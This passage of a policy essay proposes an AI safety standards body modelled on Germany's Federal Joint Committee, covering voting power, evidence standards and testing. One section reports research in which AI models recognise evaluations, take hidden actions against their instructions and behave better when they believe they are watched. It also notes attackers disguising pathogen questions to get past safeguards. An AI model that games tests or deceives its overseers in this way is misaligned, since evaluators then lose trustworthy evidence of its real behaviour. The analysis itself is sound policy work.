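The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting the situations in which a voter could change the result by switching, and expressing each voter's count as a share of the total for all voters. Suppose each bench votes as one and the impartial members decide separately, which makes five voters. The insurers then face 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes from the other four.

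- If the providers vote no, the insurers decide the result when two or three impartial members vote yes. That happens in four combinations.
- If the providers vote yes, the insurers decide the result when no more than one impartial member votes yes, which is another four.
- The providers are in the same position, so each bench has eight decisive situations.
- An impartial member decides the result only when exactly one bench and one other impartial member vote yes. That happens in four combinations.

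The two benches have 8 votes each and the three impartial members have 4 each, for a total of 28. Each bench therefore has 2/7 of the votes, and each impartial member has 1/7. Together the impartial members have 3/7, more than either bench, so it matters a lot who appoints them.

Published figures are quite different. Brechtel (2015), in *Macht-Gremien oder Gremien-Macht*, treated the hospitals, doctors and dentists as separate voters and the impartial members as a single one. He used the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often each voter tips a coalition into a majority across every order in which voters could join. When a majority takes seven votes, the insurers have 50 percent of the power. The hospitals, the office-based doctors and the impartial members have 16.67 percent each, and the dentists have none. Brechtel concluded that the insurers are overwhelmingly strong. His article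 appeared in a yearbook published by one of the largest sickness funds, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the insurers' power.

The insurers have an advantage in his figures because one association holds all five of their votes. If the providers voted together, there would be three blocs with five, five and three votes. Any two blocs could win together, so each would have a third of the power.

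Brechtel's remedy is one vote for each organisation. That would make the five voters formally equal but give the three provider associations a majority over the insurers and the impartial members combined. On an AI body, the same rule would give more votes to whichever side founded more associations.

Both indices treat every combination of votes as equally likely, though in practice benches negotiate beforehand and some alliances never form. Brechtel also points out that the indices don't measure the power to put a topic on the agenda or keep it off.

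The committee has a higher threshold, nine votes, for decisions that stop the funds from paying for a service they have covered until now, unless the decision mainly affects only one provider sector. One bench and all three impartial members together have only eight votes. If each bench votes as a bloc, either can therefore veto the decision, and the impartial members have no power. Brechtel calculates that if the provider bench splits, the impartial members have 20 percent of the power and the insurers 53 percent.

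If a decision passes although all the impartial members present and every delegate of at least one association voted against it, it takes effect only if a later session confirms it. This can help a provider group when the insurers strike a deal with the other providers. The rule doesn't help the insurers, because their five votes and the three impartial ones are already enough to defeat a proposal.

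The other rule discourages boycotts. A session normally requires all 13 votes, so a bench could try to stop a decision by staying away. But the chair can then call a second session within five weeks, which requires only that more than half of the votes and the three impartial members be present. If one bench is missing, eight votes remain and five of them pass a decision. The bench that attended could therefore win with its own five votes, provided the impartial members refuse to postpone again. A similar rule would be useful against AI developers who threaten to walk out.

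### Developers as doctors or as drug makers

The first difficulty for an AI body would be deciding what role developers should have. They could vote, as German hospitals do on the rules for their own work, or only submit evidence and comments, as drug makers do.

The usual corporatist arguments for giving AI developers a vote are that they have expertise and are more likely to comply with rules they helped set. Without a vote, they would also have little reason to reveal which rules are feasible.

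But there are very few leading AI developers. A minimum volume rule affects many hospitals, and no single hospital gains much from the federation's vote. Five seats on an AI body would be enough to give each leading developer its own, so companies would vote directly instead of through an association that has to balance its members' interests. A rule requiring tests of whether models help with cyberattacks might delay one company's next release but not its rivals', and all of them would know that when they voted.

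Business secrets make the difficulty worse. Under the G-BA rules, a drug company can mark parts of its evidence as secret, and the committee may show them only to people who need them and are specially authorised. On an AI body, an employee of a rival developer should not read a company's test results or security descriptions.

The German practice of reassigning votes by subject suggests a compromise. Developers could vote on general safety practices, such as how to protect model weights or what to report after an incident, because in those matters they resemble hospitals. When the body judges a particular model, all developers, including the one that built it, could only submit evidence and comments, as drug makers do. The boundary would cause arguments, because a general rule for models above a certain capability may in practice apply to only one company's model. Such a rule would need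 to count as a decision about that model.

Smaller developers and those that publish their model weights would also want a seat. But Brechtel's figure for the dentists shows that a single seat can give its holder no influence if the larger groups vote in blocs. The dentists' protection comes from getting all five provider votes on dental matters. Developers of open models could ask for something similar on rules that concern only them.

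### Who would sit across from them

The payer bench works in German health care because the health insurance funds bear the cost of a bad decision, and a fund that spends too much must raise its contribution rate and may lose members. The funds also have a single national association, through which they can present one position and bring paid experts.

Insurers' interests still differ from patients', because insurers have a reason to oppose even a useful operation if it is very expensive. Patients needed their own representatives even though insurers already sat on the committee, and the same would be true of people affected by AI.

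There are four plausible candidates for the payer role in AI.

**Corporate customers** are the most literal counterpart to the sickness funds, because they pay for the models. A bank that uses an AI agent on its accounts wants it to be reliable and secure, and would support strict rules on both. It has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. Business associations could represent these customers, but many also have AI developers as members.

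**Liability insurers** would be the most like sickness funds, because they would pay for harm that the developer or deployer has to compensate. They are used to assessing risk and would have reason to demand good evidence. But they cover only the risks that the law assigns to their clients and that they have agreed to insure. They can exclude AI from their policies, while sickness funds cannot exclude a disease such as cancer. Private insurance also cannot cover very large disasters. Under American law, private insurers cover the first layer of damage from a nuclear accident, plant operators jointly cover the second, and the rest is left to Congress.

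**Governments as buyers** have the money, the staff and a reason to care about people who are not anyone's customers. But they also buy AI for their armed forces and intelligence services, which may want the capabilities that a standard would restrict. A government with voting seats would also supervise a body it belongs to. Germany tried a limited version when its coalition government set up a fund of 300 million euros a year for new forms of care and gave ministries three of the ten votes on the committee that spends the money. Brechtel calculated that under a simple majority the ministries had 30 percent of the voting power on the committee, as much as the insurers, while each of the four members with a single vote had 10 percent. Critics objected that the ministries' seats contradicted the principle of self-governance.

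**Trade unions** are the most organised of the private candidates because they have members, elected leaders and long experience of bargaining with companies. They would be well qualified to help set standards for AI systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. However, they do not pay for AI, and their expertise does not extend to questions such as how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology.

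None of these groups has both of the sickness funds' advantages. A legislature could create a substitute by requiring every organisation that spends more than a certain amount on AI to join one association of deployers, whose fees would pay for experts. The association would appoint the payer bench, as the insurers' association does in Germany. It would need years to develop positions of its own, and the developers would have a head start.

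Dividing the five payer seats, with two for corporate customers, two for insurers and one for unions, would be easier, but it would split the payers in the same way as the German providers. By Brechtel's figures, five developers who voted as one would then have half of the voting power.

### A customer that also builds models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing, buy AI for their own operations, and build models. Any of them could plausibly claim a seat as a large deployer, then vote with the developers whenever the interests of deployers and developers conflict.

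The developers then have six votes and need only one of the three impartial members, instead of two, to reach seven. The four remaining payers need all three. Voting power, calculated with the Banzhaf index as for the German benches, changes as follows.

| Situation | Developer side | Remaining payers | Each impartial member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven votes needed, benches intact | 29% | 29% | 14% |
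| Seven votes needed, one payer votes with the developers | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| Nine votes needed, benches intact | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nine votes needed, one payer votes with the developers | 47% | 37% | 5% |

Under the seven-vote rule, gaining one payer seat on the 13-member committee more than doubles the developers' power and leaves the whole payer bench with no more power than a single impartial member. The German committee avoids this problem because sickness funds do not also run hospital chains and vote in their interest. An AI statute would have to exclude from the payer bench any company that builds advanced models or has a large stake in one that does. The rule on stakes may be harder to enforce, because AI developers and their biggest customers often own shares in each other or depend on each other's contracts.

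A nine-vote threshold works much better. The payers keep 37 percent of the power, but they lose their veto because the developers' six votes and the three impartial votes add up to nine.

In Germany, the higher voting threshold protects services that patients already receive. Copied literally, it would protect AI products already on the market, so developers could veto the withdrawal of a model or a practice that turned out to be dangerous. An AI body should instead require nine votes to loosen a safety rule but only seven to adopt or tighten one. The payers and two impartial members could then introduce a safeguard against the developers' wishes, and the developers could not remove it with the help of the impartial members alone.

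### People who neither pay nor use

The hardest case for this design is harm to people with no connection to the product, such as those who fall ill when a criminal uses a model to make a pathogen. Neither bench loses much by accepting this risk on their behalf.

German health care has a small version of this problem. When dentists prescribe too many antibiotics, resistant bacteria can infect people who have never been their patients. The committee runs a quality programme on dentists' antibiotic use, and on the provider side only the dentists vote on it. But the health insurance funds on the other bench insure almost nine-tenths of the population, so they will probably pay to treat any resistant infection. This gives them a financial reason to care about people who aren't the dentists' patients.

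No buyer of AI is in that position. The organisations that would bear much of the cost of an AI disaster are governments, reinsurers and health insurers, which would pay to treat the victims of an engineered epidemic. There is a case for giving some of the payer seats to these organisations instead of to buyers. They know little about AI, but they could hire people who do.

The voting rules protect outsiders least when developers and their customers agree on a lax standard. Together the two groups have ten votes, so the impartial members cannot block the standard. Under the German rules they cannot even delay it, because every delegate of at least one association would have to join them. In health care, an agreement between payers and providers is usually a good sign, but on AI risks to third parties it may only mean that neither side expects to suffer the harm.

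Adding a bench for the public does not automatically solve this. In a body with four votes each for developers, payers and representatives of the public, and one for an impartial chair, any two benches that vote together have eight votes. If a decision needs seven votes, the developers and payers can outvote the public, and the chair's vote never matters when each bench votes as a bloc. If it needs nine, they need only the chair's support. The public bench can block a decision on its own only if the threshold is at least ten, and then each of the other benches can too.

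It would be better to let the outsiders' representatives, or the three impartial members acting together, suspend a decision until a second vote, but only if it loosens a safety rule. They could also require the two benches to publish their reasons before that vote. This adapts the German delay rule by dropping the condition that one of the voting associations must join in. A majority could still get its way after the second vote, but it would have to do so in public, and the supervising agency would have had time to look at the decision.

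The right to put items on the agenda may be just as important. Developers will usually hear about a new danger first, and their customers may prefer not to know. If safety researchers or public health officials could require the body to discuss such a danger at its next session, as German patient organisations can, the two benches could not keep quiet about it.

It is much less clear who should choose these representatives. The German ordinance calls for people whom a subject affects personally, and patient organisations have members with the disease in question, but no organisation has members affected by a catastrophe that has not happened. The legislature could name existing organisations, such as public health bodies, emergency services and consumer associations, or fill some of the seats with citizens chosen by lot. The representatives would also need money for their own technical staff,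 which German patient organisations have long lacked. A levy on developers could provide it, as long as the developers had no say in how the representatives spent the money.

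## What evidence a rule must rest on

The voting members of the Federal Joint Committee rely on scientists to review medical studies. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) in Cologne reviews clinical studies. The Institute for Quality Assurance and Transparency in Health Care (IQTIG) in Berlin develops quality measures and analyses hospital data. The committee's office also has medical staff who search the literature.

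The scientists report what the studies show and how reliable they are, and the committee decides what to do in response. Under the G-BA's *Verfahrensordnung* (2026), its rules of procedure, the committee must commission a systematic review of the evidence before it judges a treatment method. Outsiders can comment on a draft, and the committee must then publish its reasons in language that insured people can understand, along with any rival drafts. An institute's findings do not bind the voting members, but these rules make it hard for them to ignore a report quietly.

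An AI body could copy this division of labour fairly easily. Britain's AI Security Institute and similar institutes elsewhere already test models for dangerous capabilities. They mostly depend on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and a founding statute could make that access a right. Deciding what should count as good evidence, and what developers may do until that evidence exists, is harder.

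### From randomised trials to expert opinion

The German rules rank studies of a treatment by how well they can show that the treatment, and nothing else, made patients better.

| Grade | Evidence about a treatment |
|---|---|
| I a | Systematic reviews of randomised trials |
| I b | Randomised trials |
| II a | Systematic reviews of prospective cohort studies |
| II b | Prospective cohort studies that compare groups |
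| III | Comparisons made in retrospect |
| IV | Case series and other studies without a comparison group |
| V | Single cases, reasoning from biological mechanisms, expert opinion without studies, consensus conferences |

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups should not differ in any other way that matters. In a cohort study, researchers follow groups that formed in some other way. If healthier patients tended to choose the new treatment, it will look better than it is.

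The committee also checks how carefully the researchers worked and whether their results apply to everyday care. It looks for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness and quality of life. When a disease is too rare for a randomised trial, or no alternative treatment exists, the committee may accept a lower grade of evidence. The lower the grade, the more thoroughly it must justify its decision. In a talk on these rules, Sauerland (2025) of IQWiG stressed that the hierarchy does not require a randomised trial for every method.

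Evidence for diagnostic tests is ranked on its own scale. A study of how accurately a test detects a disease ranks below a randomised trial of what happens to the patients, because an accurate diagnosis does not help patients if doctors cannot act on it. Much AI safety testing is still at the accuracy stage. Testers can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but finding out whether the answers would help someone make a virus requires a different kind of study.

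The choice of comparison matters as much as the grade. In a later talk, Sauerland (2025) pointed out that the evidence for putting a medical device on the European market may compare it with no treatment or a sham treatment. For reimbursement, the comparison is with standard treatment. A developer could likewise make a safeguard look good by comparing the protected model with an unprotected one. A body that sets AI safety standards should ask for comparison with the best safeguard already in use.

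### What doctors may do before the studies exist

The funds pay for a new method in doctors' practices only after the committee approves it, while in hospitals they pay until the committee excludes it. The two decisions require very different evidence. To approve a method for practices, the committee must find that it benefits patients and is medically necessary and economical. To exclude one from hospitals, the committee must find both that the benefit is not sufficiently proven and that the method lacks the potential to become a necessary alternative. Harmful or ineffective methods lack this potential. But a method can have it just because its mechanism and the early findings suggest that it will be less invasive than existing treatment or cause fewer side effects.

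The test for stopping a method in hospitals used to be easier to meet. In the proton therapy dispute, it was enough that nobody had shown the treatment worked. The legislature later added the question of whether a method has potential, which put more of the burden of proof on those who want it stopped.

Suppose doctors want to try ten new methods that nobody has studied properly, and that three work, five do nothing and two cause harm. Under the rule for practices, patients go without the three good methods until the studies are done, whereas under the rule for hospitals they get all ten, and the funds pay for seven that do nothing or cause harm. The defaults also affect makers' incentives to run studies. A maker whose product the funds do not yet cover has a strong reason to run a trial, but one whose product already sells to hospitals mostly stands to lose from it.

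Defenders of the hospital rule usually argue that hospital doctors are supervised more closely than doctors in practices, and that new treatments have to start somewhere. But Dettloff and Egger, who work for the funds' national association, observe that new methods using high-risk medical devices reach German patients mainly through hospitals. So the riskiest devices tend to enter care where the default is most permissive. Dettloff and Egger want informative clinical studies as early as possible.

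AI has a similar gap. A standard that barred only the public release of untested models would leave developers free to run their most capable systems on their own code and research. The body would need to decide the default for internal use separately.

The evidence requirement has an exception for patients with a life-threatening illness. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2005 that they may claim an unproven treatment if it offers a not entirely remote prospect of a cure or of a noticeable effect on the illness. Parliament later wrote this exception into Book V. It applies to individual patients and does not change the committee's general decision on the method.

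### Trials that the committee orders itself

If a method has potential but lacks proof, the committee can suspend its assessment and order a trial. The committee specifies the patients, the comparison treatment, the outcomes and the length of observation. The maker may pay for the trial, but an independent scientific institution has to run it, under a contract that bars the maker from influencing the result. If no maker agrees to pay, the committee does. Gottberg, Bühler and Egger (2020), in *Der Gemeinsame Bundesausschuss als Motor für die Initiierung klinischer Studien*, describe this as a fundamental change in the committee's role, from judging existing knowledge to increasingly having to produce new knowledge as well.

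Liposuction for lipedema is the best example. Lipedema is a painful disorder that occurs almost only in women and causes fat to build up on the legs and sometimes the arms. According to the G-BA's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, the committee's trial was the first randomised trial in the world to compare liposuction with standard treatment, which includes compression garments and lymph drainage. The first results showed clear advantages for surgery, and on 17 July 2025 the committee made it a regular benefit at every stage of the disease. Until then, a temporary exception had covered only the most severe stage. Patients knew whether they had had surgery, which may have influenced how much pain they reported. Still, the evidence is far better than what the committee had when it started.

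Thirteen such trials were running at the time of the report, and the committee was preparing five more. Bernhard van Treeck, one of the impartial members, warned that such trials should not become the normal way to get evidence. He thought makers should pay to show that their products work, and that the law would have to change to make that clear.

Ordered trials are an attractive model for AI, especially because the maker pays and someone else runs the study. But they only work for harms that are small enough to risk and frequent enough to count. Researchers could run a randomised trial of whether an AI agent makes more bookkeeping errors than a clerk, but not of whether a model will help to cause an epidemic.

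### How Germany judges a new drug

Prescription drugs have a third arrangement. Since 2011 the committee has assessed every new active substance right after launch, while the funds pay for it. This early benefit assessment therefore affects the price more than access.

By the day of launch, the maker must submit a dossier describing the drug's approved uses, its benefit, its added benefit over existing treatment, the number of patients who would gain, and the cost. The maker must list all its relevant trials, including unpublished ones. If the dossier is missing or incomplete, the added benefit counts as unproven. The committee chooses the treatment the drug is compared with, called the "appropriate comparator", so the maker cannot pick a weak one. IQWiG normally evaluates the dossier, and the committee decides within six months of launch.

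A drug can receive one of six grades for each group of patients.

- **Major** means a large and lasting improvement that no earlier treatment achieved, such as a cure.
- **Considerable** means a clear improvement, such as a moderately longer life or noticeable relief from serious symptoms.
- **Minor** covers smaller gains, such as fewer mild symptoms.
- **Not quantifiable** means that an added benefit exists but the data do not show how large it is.
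- **Not proven** means that the maker has not shown any added benefit.
- **Less** means that the drug is worse than the comparator.

The committee also states how certain the finding is: proof, an indication or only a hint. It rarely awards the top grade, and "not proven" is a common result even though all these drugs have passed the regulator's review.

These grades affect how much a drug can cost. According to the KVH-Journal (2026), published by Hamburg's association of office-based doctors, a drug can cost more than the standard treatment if it has a considerable or major added benefit, or if the standard has lost its patent protection. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to run trials against the best existing treatment, even though the regulator may not require them. The committee puts the savings from these assessments at 12 billion euros in 2025.

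Critics attack the assessments from both sides. Drug companies object to how the committee treats surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. In cancer trials, the usual surrogate is the time until a scan shows the tumour growing again. Companies argue that waiting for deaths makes trials far longer, and that a delay in tumour growth is itself worth something. IQWiG answers that a surrogate counts only if studies have shown that changes in it predict changes in survival or well-being, and for many cancers nobody has shown this. Committee members have also disagreed about how much such delays are worth to patients.

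The opposite criticism is that the standard is too low for rare diseases. By law, an approved drug for a rare disease counts as having an added benefit until its yearly sales to the funds pass a set limit, after which it must go through a full assessment. In 2022, IQWiG reviewed drugs that had reached this stage and found that in more than half of the cases the full assessment had not confirmed the presumed benefit. Patients may well have gained from some of these drugs, but the companies had not shown it.

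Hecken, the former chair, acknowledged both problems. In his farewell interview with Presseagentur Gesundheit in June 2026, he said classic randomised trials would no longer exist in precision medicine, where each drug is meant for a small group of patients. He called on parliament to allow registry studies, in which doctors record what happens to all patients with a disease and researchers compare treatments afterwards. He said people had been discussing his proposals for three years, but he had found nothing about them in the current bill on registries.

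Registries provide weaker evidence than randomised trials because doctors choose who gets which drug. Since 2019, the committee has been able to require data from routine care for some drugs. It first did so for a gene therapy against spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease. In the annual report, Hecken also proposed assessing drugs repeatedly and adjusting their prices to the evidence. Repeated assessment is even more necessary for AI, because a developer can change a model after it has been assessed.

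Since January 2025, EU countries have jointly described the clinical effects of new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, and from 2030 they will do so for all new drugs. Each country still decides how large the added benefit is. Makers can refer to the EU files in their German dossiers, according to BIOPRO's *Neue Arzneimittel*. AI safety institutes could likewise write one joint report on a model's capabilities, with each country deciding separately what to allow.

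### A safety rule on weaker proof

The minimum volumes resemble an AI safety standard more closely than the other procedures do. A minimum volume bars a hospital from treating certain patients because the hospital probably lacks practice, even if nothing has gone wrong there.

The idea behind minimum volume rules comes from the American researcher Harold Luft, who in 1979 found lower surgical mortality in hospitals that operated more often. *Impact of suspending minimum volume requirements for knee arthroplasty on hospitals* traces the German rules back to his work and to the many studies that confirmed his finding for other procedures. Almost all of this research is observational, since no one can randomly assign surgeons to a busy or a quiet hospital for several years.

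The committee could hardly ever set a minimum volume if it applied its usual standard of evidence for treatments. The G-BA's *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Verfahrensordnung* (2023), which rewrote the procedure for minimum volumes, requires only studies that point to a probable link between the number of cases and the quality of the result. If studies indicate that a minimum would lower the risk, the committee should set it at least high enough to exclude occasional treatment. It must also weigh the interests of hospitals and of patients, who may have to travel further.

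The minimum for very small newborns shows how much such evidence can justify. In 2010 the committee tried to raise it from 14 to 30 babies a year. Several hospitals sued, and the Federal Social Court agreed that the increase lacked a sufficient scientific basis, according to the medical news site DocCheck. The committee tried again in 2020 with a threshold of 25 and much more evidence.

The G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Regelungen* (2020) gives the evidence behind a rule change. The committee's staff found 12 observational studies published since late 2007. Of the 11 that examined deaths soon after birth, 10 found significantly fewer deaths in hospitals with more cases. The exception, from Italy, covered eight months and only hospitals that had volunteered. In two German studies, the odds of death were 34 percent and 74 percent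 higher in hospitals that treated fewer than 30 babies under 1,250 grams a year than in hospitals that treated more.

One of the German studies also sorted hospitals into 13 size classes and compared each with the largest, which gave a less consistent pattern. Mortality was significantly higher in some of the smaller classes, but in others the difference could have been due to chance. Babies in hospitals with 30 to 34 cases did slightly better than those in the largest hospitals, though this could also have been due to chance.

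IQTIG then analysed national data from 2014 to 2018. It estimated that for every ten additional babies a hospital treats in a year, the odds of death fall by about 5 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 9 percent. It found no point at which the benefit of more cases began or stopped.

Suppose a baby has a 10 percent risk of dying in a hospital that treats 15 such babies a year. If the link is causal, the same baby's risk would be roughly 9.1 percent in a hospital that treats 35. For every 1,000 babies treated at the larger hospital instead, about 9 more would survive, or between 2 and 16 across IQTIG's range. That gain is worthwhile but much too small for any single hospital to notice in its own figures.

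The curve had no natural threshold, so the committee had to choose one. It considered any threshold from 10 to 50 babies a year defensible and looked at the consequences. The figures below are from one of IQTIG's two models, which used 2018 data.

| Minimum per year | Hospitals that would qualify | Average drive to the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (the old rule) | 154 | 23 minutes |
| 25 | 131 | 24 minutes |
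| 50 | 79 | over 28 minutes |

The committee also feared that the remaining hospitals would not find enough nurses. An intensive care nurse may look after only one of these babies at a time, and a shortage could have cancelled out the gain in safety. The committee settled on 25 babies a year, roughly two a month, and phased the increase in.

Many specialists would have gone much further. The German Society of Perinatal Medicine (DGPM, 2025) estimated that concentrating care in about 50 hospitals instead of 150 would save more than 50 children a year. A joint statement published by GNPI (2026), the society of specialists in newborn care, attributes Germany's newborn mortality, which is above the European average, to too little centralisation. Sweden, which has eight top-level centres, reports better survival for the most premature babies than Germany. But comparisons between countries prove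 little on their own, and specialists at large centres stand to gain patients from centralisation.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Good hospitals may attract more patients, so quality may lead to volume as well as result from it. But large centres receive the sickest babies, which can hide part of their advantage. *Outcome in very preterm infants*, a study from a regional centre in Austria, notes that the best threshold remains unclear and cites Swiss research in which the number of cases did not explain differences in survival between centres. The link is also uneven for other procedures. *Volume-outcome relationship and minimum volume regulations in the German hospital sector* examined seven conditions with data on all inpatients from 2005 to 2007. Higher volumes were associated with lower mortality for operations on the oesophagus and pancreas and for knee replacements, but the pattern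 was unclear for the other four conditions.

Evidence that busy hospitals do better also does not show that a minimum-volume rule improves care. *Development of a core outcome set for studies on centralization* screened almost 13,700 records for studies of what such rules achieve. Only nine qualified, and all of them concerned surgery, so they cannot settle the question for newborns. In Germany, the rule also had little effect at first. From 2005 to 2007, between 5 and 75 percent of hospitals, depending on the procedure, missed the minimum but still performed the procedure.

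The committee's rules now call for an evaluation of each new minimum, covering its effects, whether hospitals comply, and whether the original link still holds. IQTIG's *Spezifikation für die Nutzung der Sozialdaten bei den Krankenkassen* (2025) sets out which data on the newborns the funds must supply for 2018 to 2025. Meanwhile, the committee decided in December 2025 to raise the minimum for first-time knee replacements from 50 a year to 100 in 2028 and 150 in 2030.

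The committee was probably right to act on this evidence. The studies mostly agreed, the possible harm was death, and the estimated extra drive for most families was a few minutes. If it had been three hours, the same studies would have justified a lower minimum.

An AI body would often be in this position. It might see, for example, that developers who let outside experts attack their safeguards before release suffer fewer serious breaches afterwards. It could not randomise developers, and there might be only five or six of them. If it waited for grade I evidence, it would never set a rule, so the German phrase "probable link" would be a more useful standard for requiring precautions. Each precaution required on that basis would have to be evaluated, because a cheap and plausible safeguard may turn out to do nothing.

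### What tests of AI models can show

Tests of AI models are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, which strengthens the case for a lower standard of proof. As of late 2026, developers and public institutes rely mainly on five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, such as expert questions or hacking tasks | The model has a dangerous skill | These testers did not bring out the skill |
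| Trials of people working with and without a model | The model helps such people | These people gained little from this model in the time they had |
| Attacks on safeguards by hired experts | Someone can get round the safeguard | These experts did not get round it |
| Staged situations in which a model could deceive or disobey | The model sometimes misbehaves | It behaved well in these situations, perhaps because it recognised a test |
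| Monitoring after release | Harm has occurred | Nobody has detected harm |

Capability tests miss skills that testers fail to bring out. A model may fail a task because the instructions were poor or it lacked a tool, then succeed a month later when a user finds a better method. Good testers therefore give the model tools and many attempts, and sometimes train it further on the task. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Leading models now solve many that were hard for them in 2025, and a test that every model passes can no longer be used to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

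Trials with people come closest to grade I. In 2025 Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with its model Claude Opus 4 and some without. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high. But planning on paper is easier than working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work related to making a virus. About 5 percent of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, against about 7 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main limitation of this careful study is that it tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

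Tests of AI models have a problem that drug trials do not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading models could tell test transcripts from records of real use much better than chance, though less well than people. In the same year, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to take hidden actions against their instructions, and the rate of such actions in one model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the researchers also found that models took fewer hidden actions when they believed they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that went with recognising a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often.

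Tests that a model may recognise are still useful. If a model deceives its testers even when it might suspect a test, that is very strong evidence against it. Testers can also make the situations more realistic or replay records of real use. But a clean result is now weak evidence on its own, and it becomes weaker as models get better at recognising tests. An AI body should therefore give it a low grade, perhaps the one German rules give to studies without a comparison group.

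### Three hundred thousand clean runs

Even perfect tests would face a sample-size problem. Suppose a body wants to know that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. The tester sends *n* requests and sees no failure.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the *n* requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 requests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 474,000.

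Medicine has the same problem. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the trial shows only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people will suffer it, so doctors discover rare side effects after approval.

A computer can send 300,000 requests quickly, so the number alone is not an obstacle for AI. The assumptions behind it cause more trouble.

The requests have to be independent. Testers usually write a few hundred situations and generate many variations of each. Suppose they have 300 situations with 1,000 variations each, and the results within a situation are weakly correlated, at 0.1. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 300,000 requests count as about 3,000 independent ones, which supports a limit of 1 in 1,000. If all variations of a situation produce the same result, the requests count as only 300, which supports a limit of 1 in 100. A tester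 who has seen no failures cannot estimate the correlation from the results.

The requests must also resemble real use, which includes attackers who search for a weakness and keep trying until something works. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for ordinary requests gives no protection against an attacker who has found a wording that always succeeds.

Finally, the model must behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. If it recognises nine out of ten test requests as tests and behaves better than usual on those, only 30,000 of the 300,000 requests are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the supported limit becomes 1 in 10,000.

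A model also handles far more requests in real use than in any test. If it handles 100 million requests a day and fails on 1 in 100,000, it fails a thousand times a day. That many failures may be acceptable if they are rude answers, but it is far too many if they give usable help with a pathogen.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by combining safeguards. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, a separate filter checks its answers, and staff review suspicious accounts. If each layer misses at most 1 in 50 cases, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss at most 1 in 125,000. About 200 trials per layer without a miss support all three limits together with 95 percent confidence, so 600 trials are enough instead of 300,000. But the layers' misses are rarely unrelated. An attacker who disguises a question about a pathogen as a question about baking may fool both the model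 and the filter. If a single trick defeats all three layers in 1 of 1,000 cases, the combined miss rate is at least 1 in 1,000, however well each layer does in its own tests. An AI body that accepts this kind of argument should therefore test mainly for failures that the layers share.

### Which default would suit rare and severe harm

As suggested earlier, a legislature could let ordinary models onto the market unless the body objects, and hold back the most dangerous ones until they pass its tests. For ordinary models, the body could follow the German procedure for drugs and ask for a dossier on the day of release. If such a model makes mistakes in summaries or gives poor legal advice, customers and courts will find out, and the developer can correct it.

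The default is stricter because a single event could kill very many people before anyone could learn from the data, and because the developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights. But waiting also has drawbacks, because scientists and doctors would go without the model in the meantime, just as women with lipedema paid for surgery themselves or did without it.

The stricter default needs a standard of proof that developers can meet. If the body required test results showing a failure rate below one in a million, no developer could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban that parliament never voted for. Two other routes to approval are more practical. A developer could show that the model falls far short of the dangerous skill, even when skilled testers with full access try to bring it out. Or it could accept that the model has the skill and show that several safeguards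 hold against outside experts who know how they work.

Developers have already used something like this default voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for biological and similar weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies treated missing evidence as a reason for more protection, but each decided for itself and could decide differently next time, for example if a competitor is ahead.

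The standard of proof should also depend on whether the body is adding or removing a safeguard. A probable link to severe harm should be enough to require one, as it is for minimum volumes. Removing one should require stronger evidence, ideally from a period in which some developers used the safeguard and others used a replacement. This matches the voting rule proposed earlier, under which loosening a safety rule takes more votes than tightening one. If the standard were the same for both, developers could argue that a safeguard is unnecessary because there has been no disaster since they introduced it, but that could mean either that the safeguard worked or that the danger never existed.

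A limited release could fill the gap between a ban and full approval, as ordered trials do for treatments. The developer would offer the model to a few thousand vetted users, pay an independent institute to monitor how they use it, and end the release if a result agreed in advance occurred. Such a trial would reveal common problems and new methods of misuse. It would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes, since 3,000 users without an incident rule out only a rate above 1 in 1,000 users. It would also not work for models with downloadable weights, because the developer could not end the trial.

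An exception like the German one for life-threatening illness would be useful for AI as well. In an epidemic or a large cyberattack, the people defending against it may need a model that the body has not yet approved. The founding statute could let a public authority give named defenders supervised access to it for a limited time, without changing the rule for everyone else.

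## How long a standard takes

The Federal Joint Committee can decide within two months what the funds will pay for a new vaccine, but it took eleven years to decide on liposuction for lipedema. An AI body with the same design could take anywhere between two months and eleven years, depending mainly on the question and on who prepared the evidence.

### From application to force

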